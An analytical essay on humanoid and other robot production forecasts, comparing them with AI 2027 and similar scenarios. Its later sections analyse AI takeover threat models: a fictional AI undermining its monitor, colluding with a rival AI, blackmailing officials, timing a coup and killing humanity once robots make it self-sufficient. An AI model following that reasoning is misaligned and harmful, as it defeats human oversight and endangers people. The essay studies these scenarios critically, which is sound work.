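Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, but Denain and Rivière trust that trend least, for two reasons. First, few humanoids are made so far. A company can double production from 500 robots a year with a bigger workshop and some new staff, but doubling from 500,000 takes new factories and suppliers. Second, today's humanoids can't do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or publicity. We can infer little from those sales about how many robots a factory owner would buy.

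Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight. Humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines because demand hasn't justified it. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031, though they consider this much more speculative than their projections for other robots.

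The quadruped trend is better evidence, because companies buy these machines to do a job. Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms do far more manufacturing than humanoids or quadrupeds, but production of them takes eight years to double. It sped up in the 2010s after a long plateau, when China expanded its factories.

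### Humanoid production in 2026

Growth continued at about the same pace in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode (2026) reported 19,100, up from about 5,100. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000, an increase of 432%, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. By these counts, shipments doubled every five to six and a half months.

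A Chinese industry committee claimed far more, over 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Counts for 2025 differ too. Omdia counted a little over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Chinese shipments at 14,400, about 80% of the world total, which implies a total of about 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 16,000 as Denain and Rivière. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a humanoid, since one recent model, Galbot's S1, has two arms but moves on wheels. Growth rates are more reliable than totals because each compares a firm's count with its own earlier count.

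Growth may have slowed since then. Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and 38,000 so far in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (IT之家, 2026). That leaves an average of about 11,000 per quarter in the first half. Quarterly shipments therefore rose by 45% in the four and a half months between the midpoints of the two periods, a rate that would double them about every eight months. A single quarter is too little to establish a new trend.

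The total production of AGIBOT, the largest manufacturer, has grown quickly, but its quarterly output has been roughly flat. AGIBOT (2026) announced its 10,000th humanoid on 30 March 2026, and by September it had made 20,000, doubling its total in about half a year. But it shipped about 9,700 robots in the first half, an average of about 4,850 a quarter, and its 28.8% share of third-quarter shipments comes to about 4,600.

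Few of these robots do factory work. In the first half of the year, over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and another 19% to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and AGIBOT expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint's analysts still describe factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, and they think clearer growth is likely in the first half of 2027. So Denain and Rivière's doubt about demand still applies, even though the robots are selling well.

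### How far this is from a million a month

A million humanoids a month is 12 million a year, which is 750 times the 2025 figure, or about 9.6 doublings. Production would have to double every 4.4 months to reach that rate in the 42 months from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2028, or every 3.8 months if counted from the end of 2025.

By the third quarter of 2026, factories were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year, four times the 2025 figure. Output had therefore doubled twice, and the table shows when it would complete the remaining 7.6 doublings at different growth rates.

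| Output doubles every | Where the rate comes from | A million humanoids a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 months | needed to match the race ending | end of 2028 |
| 6 months | growth up to the first half of 2026 | spring 2030 |
| 8.3 months | growth between the first half and the third quarter of 2026 | late 2031 |
| 14 months | IDC's forecast for 2030 | 2035 |

The last row comes from IDC (2026), which forecast in April that companies would ship just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. This is about ten times the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026. Omdia expects yearly shipments to pass a million only in the early 2030s. Forecasts like these assume ordinary progress, and they can be too low even if progress is ordinary. Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026, but Chinese manufacturers had apparently passed that number by the end of September.

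At today's rates, humanoid production won't reach a million a month by the end of 2028. It fits better with the later dates of mid-2030 and mid-2033, which follow from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April 2026 medians. If production doubled every six months, it would reach a million a month by 2030 without any help from superintelligence. But theme parks and laboratories can't use 12 million humanoids a year, so production can only keep doubling for that long if the robots become useful workers.

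### Which robots the scenario needs

In 2025 the world made 49 million drones and wheeled robots, about four million a month. By the loosest definition of a robot, production had already passed AI 2027's figure when the scenario came out. AI 2027's list of robots is narrower, but it includes vehicles and drones as well as humanoids and machine tools.

Its argument depends on robots that can build and run factories. This work includes lifting machines into position, connecting cables, replacing worn tools and finding out why a conveyor has jammed. People do it today in buildings designed for people, so the robot economy needs machines with arms and capable hands that can move about on legs or wheels. It also needs fixed arms and machine tools for repetitive steps. Robot vacuum cleaners don't contribute to this work, and drones can inspect a building site but do little of the building.

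Factories made about 586,000 useful robots in 2025, counting only humanoids and robotic arms. Twelve million a year is 20 times that, or 4.4 doublings, so production would have to double every eight to ten months to get there by the end of 2028. Quadruped production has grown almost that fast. However, nearly all of the 586,000 were arms, and a million arms a month would still leave most installation and repair work to people. This fits the early zones in AI 2027, where human workers do the physical work. It becomes a problem once the robots are supposed to multiply faster than the supply of workers allows.

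### A car line that now makes robots

Tesla has done on a small scale what AI 2027 expects across the car industry. In early May 2026 it stopped making two of its car models at its factory in Fremont, California, and began converting the space to make its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla cleared the old line in 46 days. On 21 October it announced that production had begun on its high-volume Optimus lines, less than six months after the last of those cars. That is slightly faster than other recent refits of American car plants, and it supports the scenario's assumption that a car factory can switch to robots quickly.

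Getting to full output is a separate problem, as it was at Willow Run. Tesla was making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information, summarised in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). Tesla hasn't published production numbers or a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The Fremont lines are supposed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. If "several hundred" means 400, they were running at about 2% of that rate in August.

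| Company | Made or shipped | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT | 20,000 in total by September 2026 | |
| Unitree | over 5,500 in 2025, over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its factory model in 2026 |
| Tesla | several hundred a week in August 2026 (reported by The Information) | over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, and eventually 10 million a year in Texas |

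Unitree's 2025 figure comes from Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), and Unitree's 2026 figure comes from Counterpoint. The date for Tesla's 20,000 robots a week comes from ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

To meet that date, Tesla would have to double its output about every three months from August 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that growth would be slow at first. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest part limits how many robots Tesla can finish. If Tesla did meet the target, Fremont alone would make 87,000 robots a month at the end of 2027. That is close to the figure in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where converting a tenth of American car factories yields 100,000 robots a month in early 2028.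 With the Texas factory, which is still under construction, Tesla's targets add up to more than 900,000 a month, but Tesla gives no date for the Texas target. Outside companies won't receive any robots until about the end of 2027.

Tesla keeps most of the robots it has made for testing, training and collecting data, so shipment counts may leave them out. At 400 a week, Tesla would make about 5,000 a quarter, slightly more than AGIBOT ships. World production could therefore be noticeably higher than the shipment figures, but still far below 12 million a year.

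### What would happen if demand suddenly rose?

Denain and Rivière project what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling about every nine months. The 2026 figures are consistent with this, since output would have to double only every ten months from the third quarter of 2026 to reach that level.

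Applying growth rates from past demand shocks, including wartime ones, gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. A more detailed look at factories and parts gives lower numbers, because building new factories would take much of 2028, leaving only about two years of fast production, and gearboxes would be scarce at first.

| Yearly production rate at the end of 2030 | Achievable | Plausible | At the high end |
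|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière think the highest figure for humanoids would probably require robots with simple hands. Even the top of the plausible range is below a million humanoids a month, and that range is for two years after AI 2027's date for a million robots of all kinds.

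The projection leaves out superintelligent AI to direct the expansion and robots that help build other robots, both of which the scenario relies on. It therefore works best as a baseline for what people could do by themselves. For AI 2027's dates to hold, AI would have to beat that baseline by at least two years. Most of that gain would have to come from better management, because capable robots would be scarce at first.

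Robots building robots would matter later, once factories had made enough of them. In a podcast conversation, Sevilla and Edelman, both researchers at Epoch AI, considered how many that would take. One suggested that 100,000 robots might be enough to speed up robot production substantially, while the other thought robots would have to do at least as much of that work as people do. These thresholds may be nearly the same, since Denain and Rivière estimated that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, not counting those who make the parts. Companies will probably have made 100,000 humanoids by the middle of 2027, but that won't be enough for robots to speed up their own production, because hardly any of them will be able to build a robot.

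Sevilla and Edelman thought it would take about three years to get from the first 10,000 suitable robots to around 100 million. At $100,000 each, the first million robots would cost investors $100 billion, 10 million would cost $1 trillion, and 100 million would cost $10 trillion. The last sum is more than Americans now invest in a year, so it would be possible only if the earlier robots had already proved very profitable.

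### Is robotics mainly a software problem?

If Aschenbrenner is right that robotics is mainly a machine-learning problem, superintelligence could make existing robots far more useful with a software update. A contributor to the discussion in Asterisk similarly said that if today's robot bodies are good enough, what matters is how many there are, but that their thumbs may not be dexterous enough or their hands may not have a good enough sense of touch. Roboticists disagree about whether today's bodies are good enough.

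Recent work on robot software gives Aschenbrenner some support. Many companies now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Some combine these with world models, which predict what will happen next, such as a tilted cup spilling. Counterpoint says this combination copes better with changing surroundings and can handle new tasks with few or no examples, but it gives no test results. In March 2026 Galbot announced a successful trial on battery maker CATL's production lines, where its robot reportedly adapted quickly to unfamiliar surroundings. Galbot's robots have also gone from a trial to daily use in pharmacies. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because the products change often and the shops stay open around the clock, which exposes faults that laboratory tests miss.

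Optimus has done less well. The Information found that the robots in Tesla's factories stay in supervised areas and do tasks that engineers have programmed for them. They can't yet handle general work. Musk has promised a video of Optimus doing tasks under AI control instead of preprogrammed movements, but a video would be weaker evidence than months of ordinary use.

A lack of training data is part of the difficulty. Tesla can collect driving data from millions of cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. It plans to train 10,000 to 20,000 robots on many kinds of task, and making that many at 400 a week would take six months to a year. So even if robotics is mainly a software problem, solving it may depend on how fast factories can make robots. Superintelligent AI might avoid the delay by learning in simulation, as Aschenbrenner suggests, if the simulation models things like friction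 and soft materials accurately enough.

Simulation and video are weakest at capturing touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-robot company iRobot, has argued that robots won't learn dexterity from watching people, because a video doesn't record what the fingers feel. When someone plugs in a cable behind a machine, for example, their hand hides the socket, so they feel for its edge, turn the plug until it fits and push harder when it starts to slide in. A camera records roughly where the hand went, but not how hard it pressed or what made the person turn the plug.

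This is a good objection to learning from video alone, but it is weaker against robots that have touch sensors and practise for themselves. Engineers can also avoid some of the problem by giving the cable a plug that is easier for a robot to fit. Good software can sometimes make up for a simple gripper, as in Physical Intelligence's work. But a robot that repairs existing factories has to handle the plugs already there. In Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee argued that today's humanoids are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects, and that AI would still need this skill, among other things, before it could do without human labour.

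Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have become more optimistic about robot learning. In July 2026, 112 of them put the chance that a robot that learns tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 will be on sale before 2030 at 74%, up from 45% in October 2025 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). On a second question, which tests dexterity more directly, 19 forecasters estimated August 2030 (*When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*). They listed new models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind, both from April 2026, as reasons to expect it sooner, and the need for millimetre precision with several parts at once as a reason for delay. Assembling a computer is much easier than making a robot factory work, so a date of 2030 fits badly with the robots AI 2027 projects for 2028, unless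 superintelligence brings it forward.

On the third question, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated in October 2025 that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. AI 2027's factories would make that many robots in three and a half months. The last two estimates are weak evidence because they come from so few forecasters.

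Perfect software would also have few robots to control. Companies shipped about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026. If every one became as capable as a person and worked around the clock, they would do the work of about 230,000 people on 40-hour weeks, roughly five times the workforce of Willow Run. Many are small models built for performances and research, so the actual figure would be lower. A software breakthrough would raise demand for robots immediately, but building them would still take years at the rates Denain and Rivière project, or less if AI could speed up the factories.

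### Hands that break

The hand is also the hardest part to manufacture. The Information's report describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality in large quantities. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), in October Musk still named hands, durability and AI as the unsolved problems, and XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same ones. Tesla says its production process is now good enough for a commercial product, but it expects to keep working on the robot's reliability and service life until the end of 2027.

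Complicated hands break down more often because there is more in them to fail. If each of the roughly 100 actuators in an Optimus robot's two hands had a 99% chance of lasting a month, and they failed independently, both hands would get through the month intact only

0.99^100 = 37%

of the time. To raise that to 90%, each actuator would need a 99.9% chance. Better software can reduce the strain on a hand by making it grip more gently, but it can't stop the gears from wearing out.

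Breakdowns also limit how many robots can be in service at once. Factories making a million robots a month can keep 60 million in service if each lasts five years, but only six million if each lasts six months. After that, every new robot replaces a broken one. Binder's example of a robot that pays for itself in six weeks likewise requires one that can work for 1,000 hours without expensive repairs. Robots might repair one another, but they would need dexterous hands to replace a broken finger joint.

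## How do other detailed scenarios date the same step?

Other detailed scenarios imply that factories will reach a million robots a month between 2029 and 2032. That is not much later than in *AI 2027*, which dates this step to the end of 2028. The scenarios differ far more on the order of events.

L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* on the blog No Set Gauge in early 2025, shortly before AI 2027 came out. In it, AI becomes superhuman at coding in 2028, and mass-produced robots follow about four years later. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) reverses the order, with China having 200 million robots before AI can do all the work of a programmer. Romeo Dean, a co-author of AI 2027 who posts as romeo, wrote the story in three days and warns that it isn't well researched.

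| | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | A History of the Future | A 2032 Takeoff Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding or AI research | by the end of 2027 | March 2027 | 2028 | January 2033 |
| Superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 | December 2027 or April 2028 | no single date; far above people at maths and coding by 2030 | summer 2033 or June 2035 |
| Robots become useful | within a few years of superintelligence | 2028 | from 2029, in homes, warehouses and factories | 2028 in factories, by 2032 on building sites |
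| Mass production | early 2030s (inferred) | a million a month in 2028 | 40 million humanoids in 2033 | 100 million a year in China in 2032 |
| Growth | world economy grows 30% a year or more | robot economy doubles in about a year, then faster | robot capacity grows fourfold a year, later up to 7.5-fold | output doubles about every 11 months, then the stock doubles monthly from late 2035 |
| Country in front | a race between America and China | America, with China close behind | America | China in robots; either country in AI |
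| What holds robots back | software, real-world tests, building the first batch | buying equipment and converting factories | training data, then energy, land and regulation | training data, until 2028 |

### Later AI or slower robots?

A scenario's date for mass-produced robots depends on when advanced AI arrives and how long robots take after that. Automated coding is the best starting point for measuring that delay, because the scenarios define superintelligence differently. The most convenient endpoint is AI 2027's milestone of making a million robots a month.

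Neither of the other two scenarios says when production reaches a million robots a month, but their numbers imply a date. In *A History of the Future*, companies ship 40 million humanoids in 2033. If shipments grow fourfold a year, as robot capacity does in the scenario, they pass a million a month in the second half of 2032. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China goes from installing 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 to making 100 million robots a year in the first half of 2032. If growth is steady between those points, the rate doubles about every 11 months and passes a million a month around the middle of 2029. The date is probably no later than that, because with steady growth China would have made only about 130 million robots by 2032, and in the scenario it has 200 million.

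| Scenario | AI automates coding | A million robots a month | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | March 2027 | end of 2028 | 21 months |
| A History of the Future | 2028 | second half of 2032 | about 4 years |
| A 2032 Takeoff Story | January 2033 | around mid-2029 | robots come 3½ years earlier |

*A History of the Future* puts mass production of robots about three and a half years later than AI 2027 does. A little over one of those years comes from AI arriving later, and the rest comes from robots taking longer to follow. Aschenbrenner's "few years of delay" is also closer to the lag between AI and robots in *A History of the Future* than to the one in AI 2027.

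In romeo's story, AI automates coding almost six years later than in AI 2027, but robot production reaches a million a month only about half a year later. Most robots in 2029 can only repeat fixed movements, pick things up and put them down, or move around a factory. By 2032 most can do simple manual work such as construction and installation, and a few can do skilled jobs. If we count only robots that can do such work, mass production comes roughly three years later than in AI 2027, but still before AI can replace programmers.

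The million robots also include different kinds of machines in each scenario. L Rudolf L's figure covers only humanoids, romeo's includes factory arms, and AI 2027's includes vehicles and drones. The same date would be a bolder forecast for humanoids than for the other two groups.

Recent production fits *A History of the Future* best. Companies were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. To reach the scenario's 40 million in 2033, shipments would have to double about every nine months, which is close to the most recent rate. If romeo's 100 million robots were all humanoids, output would have to double every six and a half months until 2032. If they also included factory arms, combined output would have to double every eleven months, but arm production has lately taken eight years to double.

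### A scenario that delays superintelligence on purpose

In *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues describe what they think governments should do, so its dates aren't forecasts in the same sense as AI 2027's. In the scenario, America and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Without that decision, it would have arrived in 2030.

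The 2030 date is about two years later than in AI 2027. If production reached a million robots a month one year after superintelligence, as in the race ending, it would do so in 2031. But the group is far from certain about when AI will surpass people. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the group expects AI companies to build AI smarter than humans in the next one to ten years. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier by August.

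A ten-year delay would also affect the gap, because robot makers would have until 2040 to collect training data, build factories and cut costs, using AI that was already useful but not superintelligent. At the current growth rate, they would be making a million humanoids a month long before then, if customers wanted that many. So if AI were slowed down, robots might come before superintelligence, as in romeo's story, unless governments restricted robots too.

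### How much can software do for robots?

The gap is short in AI 2027 because superintelligence designs the robots, writes their software and manages the factories. In L Rudolf L's scenario, AIs do all of this too, but they only about double the speed of robot development in 2028. The main difficulty is training data, because developers have to put robots into homes, warehouses and factories to learn from many different situations. Simulation helps but doesn't remove that need. AI makes the learning software more efficient, so robots need fewer examples, but someone still has to build the robots and find places for them to work.

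The lower speed-up explains only part of the delay. If AI made factory conversion twice as fast as at Willow Run, instead of five times as fast, AI 2027's zones would still reach a million robots a month in early 2030. The rest of the difference comes from the time spent gathering data and from AI that improves less suddenly. In *A History of the Future*, expensive experiments slow AI research, and the AIs are no better than good human researchers at judging which experiments to run. Around 2030 they are still about as good as people at long projects where success is hard to measure, such as converting an industry to make robots.

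L Rudolf L also posted the story on LessWrong, a forum where several readers criticized this part. One asked why AIs would still lack these skills in 2031, when people acquire them within a lifetime, and why AI companies wouldn't have found a workaround. This reader estimated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the stage that the story reaches in 2027 or 2028. Another thought that AI progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that AI keeps improving in the story, but people hardly notice because intelligence no longer limits what they can do. A third offered some support for the slower pace, arguing that the rapid growth in computing power behind recent progress can't continue past 2030.

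The question about long projects is the hardest for L Rudolf L to answer, because the slow handover to AI depends on the answer. But the reply about limits is still somewhat persuasive. An AI with excellent judgement would waste fewer experiments and might need less robot data, but it would still have to test robot hands on real objects and wait to see how quickly their gears wear out. Better judgement could therefore shorten the four-year gap considerably without reducing it to AI 2027's 21 months.

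romeo avoids the problem by solving robot learning early, with AI that is well below superintelligence. By 2028, AI can generate realistic simulated worlds that run for hours, and robots practise in them. Developers had been training robot models with about a hundredth of the computing power that they used for language models, so once they have the data they can catch up within about a year. No AI has to become superhuman first.

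This is possible, but romeo offers little evidence for the date and says the robot forecast was "mostly based on vibes" about realistic video. After writing the story, romeo came to favour three other sources of data: simulations that programmers build with AI's help, recordings of people who wear cameras and sensors while they work, and warehouses full of robots whose attempts an AI grades. The last two would take longer to set up than generated video, because they need many people or many robots. The 2028 date could still be right, but with these sources it would need a new argument.

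### Customers or governments

In *A History of the Future*, the robot industry grows for several years by selling to ordinary customers. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029, each for the price of a cheap car, and has a long waiting list. By late 2031 it is shipping a million a year, about half the household market, and other companies sell several million robots for factories and similar work.

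Selling to households slows the industry down because families won't buy a robot until it is safe, reliable and affordable. It also brings political pressure from voters. In the scenario, a 2033 American law bars robot companies from selling services directly to consumers. Instead, local people borrow money to buy, say, ten plumbing robots and need a licence to rent them out in one district. Mining and defence are exempt, so the law protects small businesses but does little to slow the growth of heavy industry.

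In L Rudolf L's scenario, competition between governments then drives the robot buildup. In 2034 China lets living standards stagnate to put more resources into robots, and both China and the US fear that falling behind would leave them powerless. In AI 2027, governments do this in 2028, before there is a mass market. Its special economic zones can use clumsy or dangerous robots that no family would buy, and a single planner decides how many to build. This makes production faster, but it depends on governments acting before most people have seen a useful robot. L Rudolf L's politicians act after robots have become familiar, which seems more likely unless superintelligence persuades them sooner.

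In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, only about a tenth of the robots work in homes. China subsidises its chip industry heavily and centres its AI strategy on cheap energy and robots, but there are no special zones and no emergency. The number of robots grows mainly because they become cheap. A Chinese robot costs about $20,000 in 2024 and $2,000 in 2032, a 24% fall for each doubling of yearly output. That is slightly more than the 20% Todd assumes for humanoids. However, the robots of 2032 have to do much harder work than the arms of 2024, so the $2,000 price is probably harder to reach than this comparison suggests.

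### What China's factories are worth

In romeo's story, America has 40 million robots in 2032, a fifth of China's total. Each country has spent about $400 billion on them, but an American robot costs $10,000, about five times as much as a Chinese one. romeo later widened the estimate of China's lead to between four and ten times.

Whether this lead matters depends on how fast AI improves after it automates coding. The story has a fast ending and a slow one. In the fast ending, an American company discovers how to train AI with about a thousandth of the data, and has superintelligence by the end of summer 2033. China's 200 million robots make no difference, because there is no time to turn them into computing power.

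In the slow ending, AI improves by learning on the job, and China has time to use its factories. Robots help to build and run chip plants, and between 2031 and 2034 chip production grows eightfold in China and fourfold in the West. By 2034 an American AI company pays $2,500 for as much computing power as a Chinese company gets for $500. American companies spend two to three times as much on chips, but China still gets about twice the computing power. China develops superintelligence in June 2035.

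The step from robots to chips is the weakest part of this argument. A robot that can install pipes in a chip plant doesn't help make the precision optics inside the machines that print the chips. China must make those machines for itself, and in the story it does so by 2031. After talking to experts, romeo concluded that it would probably take longer, and now gives that pace only about a 30% chance.

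In *A History of the Future*, China loses its lead in industrial robots in the early 2030s because America's robot boom begins slightly earlier. Chinese organisations are two or three years behind in adopting AI, which L Rudolf L treats as more important than their experience of building machines. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since China made about 80% of the world's humanoids in 2025. America is far behind, but it could still catch up if better software made up for more expensive hardware.

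### How fast robots multiply afterwards

L Rudolf L measures robots by the number of human workers they could replace. A humanoid counts as two workers, because it can work longer hours. By this measure, the robot workforce equals about 1 billion people in 2035, 3 billion in 2036, 15 billion in 2037 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. The doubling time falls from 7.6 months in 2036, when raw materials are scarce, to about four months in 2040.

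A reader objected that the economy seemed to double only about once a year for decades, and expected robots to multiply as fast as grass within a year or two. The published growth rates are higher than this reader thought, but still far below that of grass. The same disagreement came up over Mars, which robot factories are due to cover by 2055. That takes about 25 doublings from one square mile of factory. One reader thought a doubling a year was reasonable for technology slightly better than today's, but argued that superhuman AI would have invented something much faster by 2040. At L Rudolf L's rate for Earth in 2040, 25 doublings would take less than nine years.

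In the slow ending of romeo's story, the Chinese superintelligence takes control of nearly a billion robots in late 2035, and their number then doubles every month, which would make two trillion after eleven months. L Rudolf L's scenario reaches about the same number in 2040. Before superintelligence, romeo's robots multiply quite slowly, since growing from 200 million to a billion in three and a half years requires little more than doubling yearly output. Nearly all of the later speed therefore comes from inventions in mining, materials and physics that romeo mentions but doesn't describe.

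Energy would be a problem at this scale in either scenario. At 500 W each, 2.25 trillion robots would need about 1,100 TW, some 60 times what the world uses now. Doubling that supply every one to four months would require something like Binder's short-lived solar panels, which have been proposed but not built.

### What agreement between these authors is worth

Three of the scenarios date the production of a million robots a month to within four years of one another. This agreement would be good evidence if the authors had worked separately, but their community is small. Dean helped to write AI 2027 and AI 2040, and first tried this kind of exercise at a workshop that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran while planning AI 2027. Kokotajlo also commented on a draft of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. L Rudolf L can't have taken dates from AI 2027, because *A History of the Future* came out first. However, one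 reader welcomed *A History of the Future* as a successor to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo.

Statisticians have a simple way to show what this does to the evidence. If n forecasts are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.6. Nobody has measured the correlation between these scenarios, but it would have to be very low for four of them to count as much more than two.

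The way these scenarios are written also makes their dates more alike. romeo advises writers to pick a few trends, such as AI revenue, computing power or the number of humanoids, and extend them for three to ten years. People who extend the same trends will tend to get similar dates, and all of them will be wrong if the trend breaks. The workshop also asked for a story at least as likely as any other equally detailed one. Each author therefore describes one path and leaves out the slower ones, so the four-year spread is a poor measure of how uncertain each author is. People who expect robots to remain a minor industry until 2040 also have less reason to write such a story.

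Disagreement among writers who have read the same work is more informative than agreement, because their shared reading can't explain it. Dean helped write a scenario in which superintelligence makes mass-produced robots possible, then seven months after its release published another in which mass-produced robots come before superintelligence.

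## Do the AIs in these stories need robots before they take over?

An AI might not need robots to take control, but it would need them, or something else that could do their work, to survive without people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people probably lose control around the end of 2027, before the special economic zones exist. The AI kills nearly everyone two and a half years later, when it no longer depends on human workers.

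AI runs on chips in datacentres, which people keep powered, cooled and repaired. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon run short of fuel or break down with nobody to repair them, and the AIs would stop too. An AI with its own secure electricity supply would last longer, but its chips would still wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and it couldn't make more, it would lose half of them in under seven years. An AI trying to survive would therefore keep people alive until the robot economy was large enough to replace them.

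### Why the AI waits

In *AI 2027*, AI can copy itself long before it can keep running without people. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, an early model, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But the copies would still run on machines that people maintain and can switch off.

By December 2027, Agent-4's far more capable successor, Agent-5, could plausibly stage a coup, using the country's turmoil as a pretext. It decides against it because people could probably still cut off its power. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that people still have nuclear weapons and the advantage in physical capabilities, so a failed attempt might stop the AI permanently. By comparison, starting to settle space a few years later would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach.

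Suppose a coup had a 90% chance of success, and waiting would reduce everything the AI could ever gain by a millionth. Waiting would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance only to 90.001%.

This reasoning depends on waiting being safe. Agent-5 has already undermined the system that monitors it, and it later reaches an agreement with its main rival, a misaligned Chinese AI. An AI that expected its makers to discover its aims or replace it with a newer model might prefer a risky takeover attempt without robots to no attempt at all. So might an AI with goals for the next few years rather than the distant future.

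Agent-5 gains control without robots, though more slowly than it would by a coup. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and occasionally blackmails someone when it is sure nobody will find out. By mid-2028, the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. According to AI 2027, this part of the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Robots then make its position secure. In 2029, everyone knows the AIs could overpower them.

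In the slow ending of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the robots come before the takeover, so the Chinese superintelligence doesn't need to build an industrial base in secret or wait for one.

*AI 2027* gives two slightly different accounts of when its AI decides to kill people. In the full story, Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs, waits unusually long to be certain of winning. It acts in mid-2030, when it finds people "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. In the short summary on the scenario's website, the AI acts once there are enough robots. The two accounts are compatible, because robots could make the killing possible and competition for land could then give the AI a reason to do it. But if robots multiplied more slowly than in the story, the two accounts would lead to different dates.

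### What counts as self-sufficient

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone. AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the AIs, their chips and power supply, the industries that produce both, and the robots that run those industries.

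This standard is demanding because the AIs would have to grow as well as survive. At first they could make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the chips they had. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers and build new datacentres and power stations. Later still, they would need new sources of energy and materials, and would have to cope with their own pollution and with dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra says today's AI clearly can't do all this.

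Cotra's milestone also depends on which jobs people have handed over. An AI might be able to run a power station but still depend on people because they had kept that job for themselves. Once AI could do every step of its own production, she thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay its use within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could try to do that supplier's work itself. That is plausible for chip design, which is done on computers, but less so for electricity, because new power plants can wait years for a grid connection.

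Cotra thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that there will more likely than not be one within ten, by early 2036. In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone is economically obsolete by late 2029, so the scenario reaches roughly this stage about six years before 2036.

### How many people would an AI still need?

Full self-sufficiency would come late, so Cotra also suggested weaker milestones in her discussion with Timothy B. Lee for Asterisk. They are based on how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size, and whether those people need special expertise or only have to follow the AI's instructions. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map all the work involved and track how the number of people needed changes.

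If making and maintaining AI would take L people without automation, and machines do a share a of the work, the number of people still needed is

N = L × (1 − a)

The table uses 30 million for L, one possible reading of "tens of millions", and compares it with an AI industry ten times as large.

| Share of the work that machines do | People needed | People needed if the industry is ten times as large |
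|---|---|---|
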